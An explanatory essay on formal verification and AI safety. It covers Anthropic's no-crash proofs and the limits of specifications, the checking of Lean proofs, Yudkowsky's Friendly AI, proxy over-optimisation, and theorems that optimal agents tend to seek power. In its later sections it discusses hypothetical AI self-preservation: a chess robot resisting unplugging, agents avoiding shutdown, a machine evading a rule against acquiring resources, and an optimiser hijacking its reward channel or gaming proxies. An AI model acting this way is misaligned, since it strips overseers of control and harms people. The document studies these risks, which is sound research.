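Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much bigger project. Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which programmers already use to feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and see whether it crashes. Each test calls the library at a particular entry point. Claude had to prove that the test program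 would exit normally on every input, and a proof checker called Rocq checked the result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits:

| | The proofs cover | They leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | other ways of calling the libraries |
| Inputs | anything under 64 MB | larger inputs |
| Behaviour | no crash, memory error or failed assertion | wrong results that no assertion checks |
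| Program | one thread, a fixed amount of memory, compiled for RISC-V processors | several threads, other processors |
| Surroundings | a model of Linux and the processor | differences between the model and a real computer |

Within those limits the result is very strong. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzz test could try almost none of them. Attackers also often use memory errors to take over computers. The work took a few weeks. Claude patched some bugs along the way, and in those cases the proof applies to the patched code, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old version.

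But "does not crash" is a weak specification, like the first one for sorting. A program that did nothing and exited would satisfy it, unless the test contained an assertion (a check that some condition holds). Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, is about logic bugs, which make software break the unwritten rules for how it should behave but rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect. For example, a login page might accept any password without ever crashing.

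Anthropic used "does not crash" because it means the same thing for every library, so nobody had to write 123 separate descriptions of what the libraries are for. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so this conclusion suits them, but the bugs in verified systems support it. Their example is an Anthropic engineer who used a couple of short prompts to ask an AI model to formalise some of the company's code, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them did not show that the rest of the code was correct. An AI model that infers the specification from the code may also copy the code's mistakes into it.

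### What is left for people to check

Anthropic's proofs run to 180 million lines according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), or a billion according to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). No one is going to read them, as De Millo, Lipton and Perlis would have expected, but no one needs to if the proof checker is reliable. People still have to read the statements that the proofs claim to prove, and Keles, who is optimistic about the technology, complains that "formally verified" can mean many different things.

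Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, explains what to check when an AI model has written a proof in Lean. Somebody has to run the checker, which can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and the check required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The checker can also be wrong. In 2026, Lean's developers had to fix a kernel bug that undermined the guarantee against invalid proofs, which Kleppmann had thought virtually impossible to get past a checker. De Moura's slides mention a safeguard against such bugs, since people can export Lean proofs and check them with separate software.

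The first thing to check, though, is whether the Lean statement is the theorem the author says it is. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily think the check covered the whole paper.

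A mistake in the statement can be very small and easy to miss. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove it would quickly find the mistake.

Nothing similar happens when a statement is too weak. If the author had accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because no number meets both conditions, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. The specification that an empty list satisfies has the same kind of fault. So a finished proof is no evidence that the specification requires enough, though it is good evidence that it does not require too much.

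That matters for another recent result, the company Axiom's machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard says the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, since a missing group would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries, because "every finite simple group is on this list" stays true if entries are added.

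Definitions also outlast the proofs that first use them, because later work builds on those definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Mathematicians can at least compare a new definition with textbooks and with examples they already understand. Similarly, programmers can try a specification on cases where they know the right answer. For example, checking whether an empty list should count as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2 would have revealed the flaw in the specification before anyone started the proof.

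## Friendly AI: the attempt to define good behaviour and prove it

A programmer can check a sorting specification against a list of three numbers and see at once whether it gives the right answer. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky began working out what a specification for a good machine would look like, and how a machine could prove that it would keep meeting the specification while rewriting its own code. He and his colleagues made some progress on the proofs but never produced the specification.

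### From friendly behaviour to an invariant

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used "Friendly AI" to mean the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. The term covered any outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, whatever design produced it. He expected twenty futurists to describe such behaviour in twenty different ways, but he thought some of their disagreements would be about facts. In his example, people on an imaginary planet disagree bitterly about which side of the road to drive on, though both parties want fewer accidents. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there.

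Other disagreements are about values, and for those Yudkowsky offered what a later heading calls "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". If everyone's preferences were laid on top of one another, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would add up. A friendly machine would aim at the centre of what remained. Yudkowsky required the result to settle questions at least as firmly as human intuition does. As an example, he said that probably 95% of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

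This is a descriptive definition. It gives the right answer about extermination, but that case is clear without a definition. Adding up preferences in harder cases would first require measuring them on a common scale, which Yudkowsky did not provide.

Other writers used the term differently. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a later forum post, collects several definitions, including an AI whose actions are beneficial to humanity on the whole, an AI "designed to be of low risk", and an AI with a stable and desirable utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are). The post warns that people can switch between broad and narrow meanings instead of making an argument. Everyone wants an AI that is beneficial on the whole, but it doesn't follow that everyone should want one with a stable utility function, because other designs might be beneficial too.

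Yudkowsky (2005) proposed a much narrower definition in *Technical definitions of FAI*, posted to a mailing list that January. He defined friendliness as an invariant that someone can prove a "recursively self-improving optimizer" will keep. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change, like the order of the second list in the sorting program. A recursively self-improving optimiser is a machine that pursues a goal and repeatedly redesigns itself to pursue it better. The proof was also to cover faulty hardware, so that one flipped bit could not ruin the machine.

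The definition gives only the form of an answer, without saying what the invariant should be, as Yudkowsky pointed out straight away. Suppose the invariant is "maximise the reward channel", where the reward comes from a big green button that people press when they are pleased. The machine might alter itself so that "reward channel" refers to an internal counter, which it can increase easily. If the formal definition still matched the counter, the theorem would hold, "but you would have proved something unhelpful". Even if "reward channel" still referred to the button, the machine would do anything to keep the reward at its maximum, even if people died as a result. A proof checker would not detect the faulty definition of "reward channel" in the first case or the bad choice of goal in the second.

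He divided the work into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants that a self-improving machine could provably keep.
2. Given one of these invariants, design a machine that proves it will keep it.
3. Find a formal way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and to check the translation.
4. "Intend something good."

The first two are mathematics. The third is the step from an informal idea to a formal specification, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said in 1979 could not be a formal proof. Yudkowsky didn't expect certainty there and suggested aiming for perhaps 90% confidence. He wanted the AI to examine the whole process that had led the programmers to write what they did, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. He admitted he was still working out how. The AI would already need a good grasp of what people count as a mistake, and a machine with the wrong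 idea of mistakes could approve a bad translation of the informal idea.

### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, had made a more concrete proposal in 2001. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness acted as a reward. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

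In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that two pictures are easy to tell apart, since their pixels differ, but it is hard to decide which of them counts as a smile. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images and 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. A vast number of these sorting rules fit any practical set of labelled photographs. If the training photographs show people, cats, boats and cars, one rule that fits them counts a molecular smiley face as a smile and another does not. The training set contains no labelled molecular smiley face,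 so it can't determine which rule the machine will learn.

Hibbard was right about what intelligent machines can recognise. Today's AI models can tell a smiley from a face, and can explain which one matters to someone concerned about human happiness. But in his proposal the engineers fix the values early, using what a simpler machine has learnt to recognise. The later machine's better understanding helps it find things that the old recogniser scores highly, but doesn't correct the recogniser. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) that this kind of search works. They evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that a good image classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

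Even with a perfect definition of "smile", the proposal would have failed, because smiling is only a proxy for happiness. The machine Yudkowsky imagined would fix people's faces in permanent smiles. Hibbard had amended the proposal in 2004 so that people's expressions of agreement would refine the machine's model of happiness, but that makes agreement the proxy, and a machine can also produce agreement without happiness.

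### A machine that has to trust its successor

Much of the mathematical work went into the second of the four problems. The main difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that

if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system T cannot prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it would prove in particular that "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

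Now suppose a machine will build a more intelligent successor only if it can prove in T that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The first machine can then reason that if the successor takes action b, T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, it must also prove in T that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe outright, so the first machine would have to go through the successor's possible actions and prove each one safe itself. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that this defeats the purpose, because if a machine could work out in advance everything its successor would do, the successor would be no more intelligent than the machine that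 built it.

One way to avoid this problem is to give the first machine a stronger system: T plus an axiom that T's proofs are trustworthy. It can then approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can approve only a machine that reasons in a still weaker system, so a machine that started with a hundred such axioms could replace itself only a hundred times.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in some settings, but left open how agents that reason with probabilities should do so. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport take up that case in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart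 Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to such agents, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time.

A complete solution would still leave designers to choose the invariant, because the argument does not depend on what "safe" means. If "safe" were replaced throughout with "increases the counter", the same mathematics would help a machine keep that useless goal through many redesigns. Yudkowsky himself said in one online discussion that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to Friendly AI, but that a difficulty people could state so exactly was rare and worth having.

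### The case for doing it formally

He wanted proofs mainly because errors accumulate. Suppose each time a machine modifies itself there is an independent one-in-a-million chance that its goals go wrong. The chance that no such error has occurred is 37% after a million modifications and practically zero after a billion. Keeping the total risk over a billion modifications to 0.1% would require a risk of about one in a trillion per modification, which no amount of ordinary testing could establish.

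Proofs avoid this build-up of error because the errors in their steps needn't be independent. In a 2005 comment, Yudkowsky wrote that if a formal system is consistent, "a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten". That is true when a computer checks each step. The physicists' argument about the Brookhaven collider had 30 steps, each with a small chance of error, and no such check. Proofs also suit computer chips, because chips are built to behave predictably and a program can read another program exactly.

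The argument is correct, but only for new errors introduced at each modification. A mistake in the invariant's definition is there from the start, and a perfect proof system preserves it. If there is a 10% chance that the definition is badly wrong, that chance is still 10% after a billion flawless modifications. The argument also depends on the number of modifications being large. A company that releases ten successive AI models, each with a 1% risk of going wrong, has about a 90% chance of avoiding trouble, and its staff can examine each model before they train the next.

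Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), did not promise certainty. In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, used the failures of "provably secure" encryption to explain that no AI could be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because the specification or the proof might always be wrong. He expected specification errors to be a worse problem for friendliness than for security, because specifying friendliness involves a lot of philosophy, which people are bad at. He suggested that an early general AI might need proofs only for a top layer that controls the rest.

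Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's position on Friendly AI by saying that if researchers prove it correct, it might work, and "if we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work". The first claim is modest and hard to dispute, but the second is a very strong prediction. It needs evidence that testing and correction will fail, and the limits of proof do not provide that evidence.

### Definitions that hold up

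John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best argument that a formal definition could succeed. *Why Agent Foundations?* starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made tiny useless ones, and when they switched to rewarding weight, it made huge useless ones. The story illustrates Goodhart's law, that a proxy stops being a good proxy once people optimise for it. Wentworth disagrees with the many people who conclude that every formal definition must fail in the same way.

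His counterexample comes from electronics. Engineers worry that a device's radio emissions might reveal its internal signals. Even if they reduce the correlation between the two to zero, an eavesdropper may still learn something. For example, let the internal signal X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be X². The correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, but anyone who receives a 0 knows that X is 0.

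Mutual information measures how much one signal reduces uncertainty about another. In this example it is about 0.92 bits. If the engineers get it to zero, the leaked signal has the same probabilities whatever X is, so no calculation on it can reveal anything about X. This holds for every possible eavesdropper, however intelligent. Wentworth calls such a definition a "True Name", a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under heavy optimisation. He thinks researchers should look for the True Names of concepts such as goals, optimisation and abstraction. The test of a True Name is whether both proof and experiment show that things fitting the definition also have the other properties people expect.

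One commenter objected that engineers can never make mutual information exactly zero, or confirm that they have. Wentworth replied that a small error everywhere does little harm. Suppose a proxy is always within ε of the true value. Let m be the option with the highest true value and x the option with the highest proxy score. Then

true(x) ≥ proxy(x) − ε ≥ proxy(m) − ε ≥ true(m) − 2ε.

If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, choosing the option with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε of true value, however hard anyone optimises. This derivation is stable in Duhem's sense, because a small error in the premise leads to only a small error in the conclusion. The danger is a proxy that is close to the true value in familiar situations but far from it in others.

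Another commenter made a more practical objection: the device might also vibrate, and engineers who haven't thought of vibrations won't include them in their calculation. The model can therefore be incomplete even when a True Name provides the right definition.

It is also an open question whether human values have a True Name. People can state exactly what they want from mutual information, as they can with the ordered pair. Wentworth writes of the True Name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists". He suggests that researchers might instead look for something simpler that leads to the right values, such as a definition of "do what I mean". Such a definition would help a great deal, but nobody yet has one that passes his test.

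### Objections from a cryptographer and two others

Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography, feared that researchers would prove a design safe and later find an error in the proof or in "the formalization of the notion of 'safety' used by the proof". He pointed out that both mistakes still happen in cryptography after decades of work on proof methods, and thought that Friendly AI researchers would not have decades to improve theirs. According to a reply in the same discussion, proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often because programmers can test an algorithm before trying to prove it correct, and because it is easier to define a correct algorithm than a secure one. Friendliness is even harder to test and define than security.

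Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, quoted Dai in a 2012 critique, part of which appears in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a very powerful AI, had a formal argument that its utility function was friendly, and had got 100 of the world's most able people to check it. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. He thought Dai had understated the problem, because programmers might formalise their intended values perfectly and find that those values led to catastrophe. The AI's picture of the world might also have a flaw that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings.

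Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%. Getting that figure from Ord and colleagues' formula takes two high probabilities, for example a 95% chance that the argument is unsound and a 95% chance of disaster if it is. He took the second from the institute's researchers, who held that even a small error would probably be fatal. For the first, he relied on the fact that complex plans usually fail without feedback. That is his best point, and it fits the other cases. Galle could look through a telescope, and programmers could fix the Wi-Fi standard after KRACK. But in Karnofsky's scenario, people switch on an all-powerful machine and get no second attempt. A commenter replied that people who didn't try to make AI friendly would do even worse. That may be true, but it supports careful work in general, including tests, rather than proof in particular.

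The AI developer Ben Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, though he directed only his own project there. In an October 2010 essay on the website of IEET, a think tank on new technologies, he raised several objections to the idea that AI without a proof of safety would probably kill everyone. One was that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, and a revision of physics might make the proof irrelevant. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because engineers still rely on Newton's theory of gravity, which physicists replaced long ago.

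Another was that any practical general intelligence would probably have to be fundamentally unpredictable. But unpredictable behaviour can still have provable limits. Nobody can tell what move a strong chess program will make without doing the same sort of calculation, yet a programmer can prove that the move will be legal. (Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued in 2006 that proofs of friendliness were impossible for more formal reasons.)

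Goertzel's objection about the definition is harder to answer. He wrote that people understand their values mostly through experience and empathy, and that nobody knows how to reduce "friendliness" to an exact goal G that a theorem could refer to. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he made the same point about Bayes' theorem, which is always formally true, though nobody can completely formalise its connection with experience. He recommended building early systems such as "artificial toddlers" and robot butlers, studying their ethics by experiment, and developing a theory from the results.

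A commenter on a related proposal, to build AI out of pure logic, argued that there is no exact translation between the physical world and symbolic descriptions, and that one that works 99.99% of the time "isn't good enough when you're talking about proof". At that rate, a machine that makes 10,000 independent translations has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. Random errors are manageable. Computer chips, for example, translate voltages into ones and zeros very well because designers leave wide margins and add codes that correct mistakes. Errors are much more dangerous if something is searching for the 0.01% of cases where the translation fails.

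### Why a near miss can be very bad

Suppose that what people care about depends on two things, a and b, and that the value of a situation is

V = ln a + ln b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of a or b helps less than the one before, and losing the last of either is terrible. Resources are limited, so that a + b = 10. The best choice is 5 of each. Now suppose the designers forget b and tell a machine to make a as large as possible.

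| a (the proxy) | b | True value V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

A weak machine that raises a from 1 to 5 makes everyone better off, and its designers have good evidence that the proxy works. A stronger machine keeps raising a, and between 9 and 9.999 the proxy improves by only 11%, but the true value falls by another 2.3 every time b shrinks to a tenth of its size, and it can keep falling without limit.

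Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person's welfare depends on several features of the world and rises when any one of them rises while the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so pushing some features up eventually means pushing others down. The machine improves, for as long as it can, a proxy that rises with some of the features and omits at least one. The omitted features then end up at their lowest possible values. Welfare falls without limit if situations with those features at their lowest can be arbitrarily bad.

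The theorem depends on that last condition, so it does not show that every imperfect definition is fatal. If the true value in the example were √a + √b, the best choice would still be 5 of each, with a value of 4.47. Maximising a alone would give 3.16, which is worse but not catastrophic. Someone has to judge whether the real things that a definition omits are more like the logarithm or the square root, and air and food seem closer to the logarithm.

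Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. The machine can hold the features outside the proxy steady, if it can identify them, or people can update the proxy as they see the results. The second method is a mathematical version of Karnofsky's feedback.

Experiments with language models show the same early rise and later fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one AI model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then optimised a language model's answers against the imitations. The original model's score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. Larger imitations did better. This is good evidence of the pattern, although the "true" score came from an AI model rather than people.

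Later theoretical results are more mixed. AI developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its behaviour before the optimisation. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this safeguard in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If very large scoring errors are extremely rare and are independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty still increases the true value. If they are not rare enough, a model can reach any proxy score without increasing the true value at all. The scoring models they tested appeared to be of the safer kind, but they warned that future ones might not be.

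### Is a physicist's job easier?

In an online discussion about proofs and AI safety, one participant accepted that physicists prove useful theorems about abstract laws. But the participant said that a physicist can "chop a small bit off the world" and study it at a certain scale, whereas an AI designer has to create something that can deal with the entire world.

Physicists can't always safely model one small part of a system as if the rest were absent. Kelvin, for example, left the moving rock of the mantle out of his model and got the Earth's age badly wrong. Learning which parts can be treated this way is hard, and usually requires a long series of measurements.

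AI designers can sometimes isolate a piece of the world. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. Existing methods could verify that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying the general's behaviour would be a different problem, because it would have far more freedom and could come up with strategies nobody had thought of. A proof that a program never alters one section of its own code also concerns a small part of the world, a chip. The claim is therefore too broad, but it is right about friendliness, since a machine can affect people through almost anything.

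*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning, describes how traditional models of rational action treat an agent as though it stood outside its environment and could model every detail of it. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, so its model has to fit inside that world, and its own parts could be modified. Astronomers, by contrast, could leave themselves out of their calculations about Uranus because nothing they wrote down affected its orbit.

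Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which a search process found a solution outside its designers' model. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm found a circuit that used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this circuit in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

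This difference matters more than the size of the world. Kelvin's omission did not make the mantle rock move faster. But when a designer leaves something out of a specification, a powerful optimiser is more likely to reach outcomes where the omission matters, because there it can raise its score on the proxy by doing harm that the specification doesn't measure.

### What became of the project

The vocabulary changed first, with Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda for MIRI, which called a machine "aligned" if it was more intelligent than people and reliably pursued beneficial goals. They kept reliability separate from the question of which goals are beneficial. They thought the answer to that question was so hard to write down that a machine would have to learn it. Most of the open problems they thought people could work on concerned reliability.

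AI technology also went in a different direction. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records an October 2013 discussion between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Even then, there was an expectation that the easiest route to general AI would be a "kluge" of machine-learning methods, quite unlike a system designed for safety. Today's leading AI models are large neural networks whose behaviour comes from training. An invariant of the 2005 kind has to refer to a written goal, and nobody can point to where a neural network's goal is written.

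In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Some of the mathematics continues elsewhere, including the work of Demski and colleagues, but the third of Yudkowsky's four problems remains unsolved.

Developers now mostly describe good behaviour in ordinary language and train AI models to interpret the description. OpenAI, for example, first published its Model Spec in May 2024. The document combines fixed rules with default behaviours that leave the models room for judgement.

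This is closer to Yudkowsky's views in 2001 than to his views in 2005. *Creating Friendly AI* asked for a machine that would not need instructions for every possible situation and would notice when a definition had "outlived the intent of the programmers". A document that uses the word "harm" without defining it mathematically cannot serve as the premise of a proof, so OpenAI has to judge its models by what they do. It can also rewrite the document when the results are bad. But developers still teach such principles partly by scoring a model's answers, and if the scorer misunderstands "harm", training will optimise for the misunderstanding.

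## Theorems that AI agents tend to seek power

Many of the people who wanted a proof that an AI was friendly believed that, without special care, a capable machine would be dangerous whatever goal its designers gave it. The argument was purely verbal at first, but mathematicians and computer scientists later turned part of it into theorems. The proofs involve counting goals and outcomes, and the totals depend on how someone divides the world into outcomes.

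### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It couldn't play while switched off, so it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid hurting people. And it would protect its goal from changes, because a version of it with a different goal would play less chess.

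Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means would help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom preferred not to call these means drives. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

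### Goertzel and Muehlhauser on "a wide range"

Goertzel, who also doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly, debated Bostrom's paper with Muehlhauser in the spring of 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he agreed that its conclusions seemed to follow from its clearly stated assumptions, but he complained that Bostrom had not justified them and said he didn't "buy them at all". For example, he cared how likely a superintelligence was in practice to want nothing but the digits of pi, not whether it could "in principle", and he expected intelligence and goals to depend on each other.

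Goertzel also found a gap between the first half of the convergence thesis, which is about what would help an agent, and the second half, which is about what agents will do. He thought that closing the gap required something like natural selection, and that careful engineers might produce a different result. A reader of the first part of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue had already answered that the drives need no evolution, because they follow from the definitions of intelligence and goals. That answer has the same weakness as the student's syllogism about Socrates. If an "intelligent" agent is by definition one that takes whatever means serve its goals, the drives do follow, but someone still has to find out whether a given machine is intelligent in that sense and what its goals are.

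Muehlhauser replied that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules. Programmers might add a rule against acquiring resources, but a superhuman machine would realise that it could do better without the rule and find a way around it. Goertzel objected to the "somewhat weaselly" phrase "wide range". A means can help with a wide range of goals and still be useless for the goals that people build into machines. If Bostrom had written "nearly all feasible" goals and situations, Goertzel would have been readier to accept the conclusion, but he would have rejected the premise. Muehlhauser did not answer this objection and told readers to judge Bostrom's paper for themselves.

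Goertzel was right that "wide range" is too vague to support a prediction. Muehlhauser's reply holds for a rule outside the machine's goals, but an agent has no reason to evade something it cares about. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that money would serve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires an agent to pursue enough power to disempower humanity, and an agent that pursues power need not pursue that much.

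### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced "a wide range" with an exact count. It used a standard model called a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between states, possibly with some randomness, and a reward for each state. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy specifies an action for every state. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a factor γ, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total.

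They then defined a quantity called POWER. For a state s,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the total reward an optimal policy would earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. So an agent has a lot of POWER in states from which it could do well at many different goals.

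Suppose an agent can go left, to a final state A, or right, to a junction from which it can choose final state B or C. It stays in its final state forever, and its only objective is a high long-run average reward. The three states' rewards are independent random draws, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The POWER of A is ½, the average of one draw. The POWER of the junction is ⅔, the average of the larger of two draws. Since each of the three final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, going right is optimal two times in three.

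The proof doesn't need rewards to be independent. Any three different rewards, say 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways. The largest goes to A in two of them and to B or C in the other four. More generally, if a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. The same argument works in much larger environments, provided that one set of options contains a relabelled copy of the other.

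"Most reward functions" therefore has a special meaning. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and list all the ways to reassign its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions make it optimal as make the alternative optimal. Their main theorem is that an agent maximising its average reward tends to end up in the larger of two suitably similar sets of long-run outcomes. The agent therefore tends not to stay forever in any particular state when there are others to stay in. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to "game over", while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions on the game's states, including ones quite unlike the usual score, make it optimal to avoid the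 ghost.

The result does not follow from the definition of POWER alone. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare an action that leads to a state with a POWER of ¾ with one that leads to a state with a POWER of ⅔, yet the second action is optimal two times in three. POWER is an average over goals, so an action can lead to higher POWER while being a detour for most goals. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same counterexample.

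The paper covers only finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and only policies that are exactly optimal, which trained systems rarely have. Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else.

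### One state or four

In the example, suppose that A means "switched off", and that the agent could switch off in any of four rooms. Listing these as four final states, each with its own reward, changes nothing about the machine or the building, but it brings the total to six final states. Only two of the six are on the right, so going right is now optimal one time in three.

| How the left-hand outcome is described | Chance that right is optimal | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
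|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Four states, each with its own reward | 1/3 | 4/5 | 2/3 |
| Four states that always share one reward | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The theorem is true under each of these descriptions, but anyone who is free to choose the description can also choose whether the agent tends to avoid shutdown.

Turner once accepted this criticism but changed his mind and replied to it in *MDPs are not subjective*. When engineers train an agent, they decide what it receives as input (for example, the image on the Pac-Man screen) and what it can do. Those decisions and how the game works determine the states. The suggestion that the red ghost is secretly 5 googolplex different "game over" states is a false claim about the agent's input. If it were true, Turner says, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

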